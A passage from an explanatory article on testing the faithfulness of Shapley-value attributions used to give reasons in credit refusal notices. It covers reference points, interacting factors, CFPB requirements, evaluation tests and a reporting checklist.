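Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the procedure as a faithfulness score for notices of a fixed length. Each comparison replaces a group of the applicant's factors with the reference values, and the comparisons are weighted by Shapley's weights. The score is the correlation between the fall in log-odds and the share of the notice's named factors that were replaced. It ranks notices by the average Shapley contribution of the factors they name, so the bank's choice of reasons always gets the top score. Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether the legal setting justifies the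 reference and the treatment of interactions.

They argue for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. One of the CFPB's example methods uses such a reference, and it helps applicants see where they fell short.

This matters for the first applicant, whose log-odds are −0.88, compared with −1.10 at the 25 per cent cutoff and −4.12 at the reference. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the procedure divides up the whole 3.24 difference from the reference. About 93 per cent of that difference lies below the cutoff, where the lender would approve.

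A closer reference could also change the main reason. Suppose people who were barely approved had credit histories nearly as short as this applicant's but far fewer inquiries. The contribution of credit age might then fall to 0.3 and that of inquiries to 0.8, which would make inquiries the main reason.

The procedure allows a reference near the cutoff. Nair and colleagues discuss using the nearest point on the approval boundary as the reference, but warn that the boundary is an estimate and that a different reference for each applicant may be hard to explain. The law doesn't require a reference near the cutoff, since the CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants.

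The law gives less guidance on interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each on their own. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either history or utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

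Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the opposite weakness. If an applicant has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. The law requires the principal reasons but doesn't settle how to treat joint effects.

In the four-factor example, the lender could avoid the problem by naming all four factors, since the CFPB's suggested limit allows that. If a model uses more factors, the lender still has to choose which to name. A Colorado law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may help with errors there. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse a loan and let them correct mistakes.

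### Matching the score to the claim

The table sets out one possible claim for each of three uses, with a test that could prove it wrong.

| Use | Claim | Score | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons for a refusal | Correcting the named factors would help this applicant most | Fall in predicted risk when each factor takes a value typical of barely approved applicants | Correcting an unnamed factor lowers the risk more than correcting a named one |
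| Debugging | The model relies on the highlighted shortcut | Change in output when only the shortcut changes | The output stays the same, and no other feature carries the same information |
| Replacing a slow exact computation | The estimates are close enough to the exact values | Largest error in each case, against exact values for the same value function | An error exceeds a limit set in advance |

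Before testing a refusal notice, the lender has to decide what it means by a principal reason. The notice naming late payments and inquiries fails the test in the table because correcting utilisation lowers the log-odds by 4. But if the lender claims only that the named factors have the largest Shapley shares of the difference from the reference, the right test is to compare them with exact Shapley values, and the notice passes. Where penalties overlap, the lender should also test correcting factors in pairs, since correcting one at a time can miss those penalties.

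A developer who is debugging a model also needs to know whether the attribution method can find shortcuts. Sarpong and Commey describe tests in which researchers plant a shortcut in the data and check whether the method finds it. They caution that the planted shortcut must match the fault the developer suspects.

A control model helps show whether a method's attributions depend on what the model has learned. Suppose a method ranks a planted timestamp first in 90 out of 100 X-rays for a model that uses the timestamp, and in 88 out of 100 for a control model that doesn't. The method is probably ranking the timestamp first because it is conspicuous, not because the model has learned to use it.

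The average error of a fast estimate is useful for comparing estimators, but an applicant who receives a notice needs a limit on the error in their own case. That limit could be half the gap between the applicant's first two reasons, since smaller errors can't swap them. Where exact values are too slow to compute even for a test sample, Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring the error against a reference computed with more computation. One of their examples compares 200 steps of Integrated Gradients with 2,000.

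The developer must also check that the fast method estimates the right quantity. Software can quickly compute exact Shapley values for a tree model's individual features, but as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes, these don't generally add up to a group's Shapley value. For the second applicant above, the Shapley values of the three measures of overdue debt add up to 4.546, while the group's value is 4.476. The difference is small here, but more computation wouldn't remove it.

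### What to report

Sarpong and Commey also propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Seven items cover what the researchers explained and how, including the model's output, the baseline, the value function and the computing budget. The other three concern evaluation:

- the result of at least one randomisation check;
- at least one faithfulness score and at least one stability score;
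- the known failures that could affect this method in this setting.

The second of these items leaves a lot of freedom, because infidelity, comprehensiveness with sufficiency, ROAR, and insertion or deletion all qualify as faithfulness scores. These scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, so a researcher could compute several and report the most flattering. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting and justifying the choices behind a score, which would make this harder.

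The checklist doesn't set a pass mark either. Its worked example for a credit model explains the probability of default and reports an infidelity of 0.012. If the errors are in units of probability, their typical size is √0.012, or about 11 percentage points. The figure 0.012 looks small on its own, but an error of that size would be serious for a lender whose average applicant has a 10 per cent risk of default. Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard.

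### What the framework cannot decide

The framework can show that two purposes favour different scores, but not which purpose should take priority. When a credit notice involves interacting features, a lender, regulator or court still has to decide whether dividing their joint effects matters more than pointing applicants to the most useful correction. Shanklin and colleagues also leave the assessment and aggregation steps in the bank's procedure for future work. The framework also cannot establish whether applicants will understand a notice or act on it, which would require user studies like those described earlier.

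The framework also assumes that the model made the decision. Shanklin and colleagues set human involvement aside, but many lenders combine a model with a loan officer's judgment. If an application passes the model and the officer then refuses it, the CFPB requires the stated reasons to come from the officer's review. Even a faithful attribution of the model's score would then be the wrong source of reasons.
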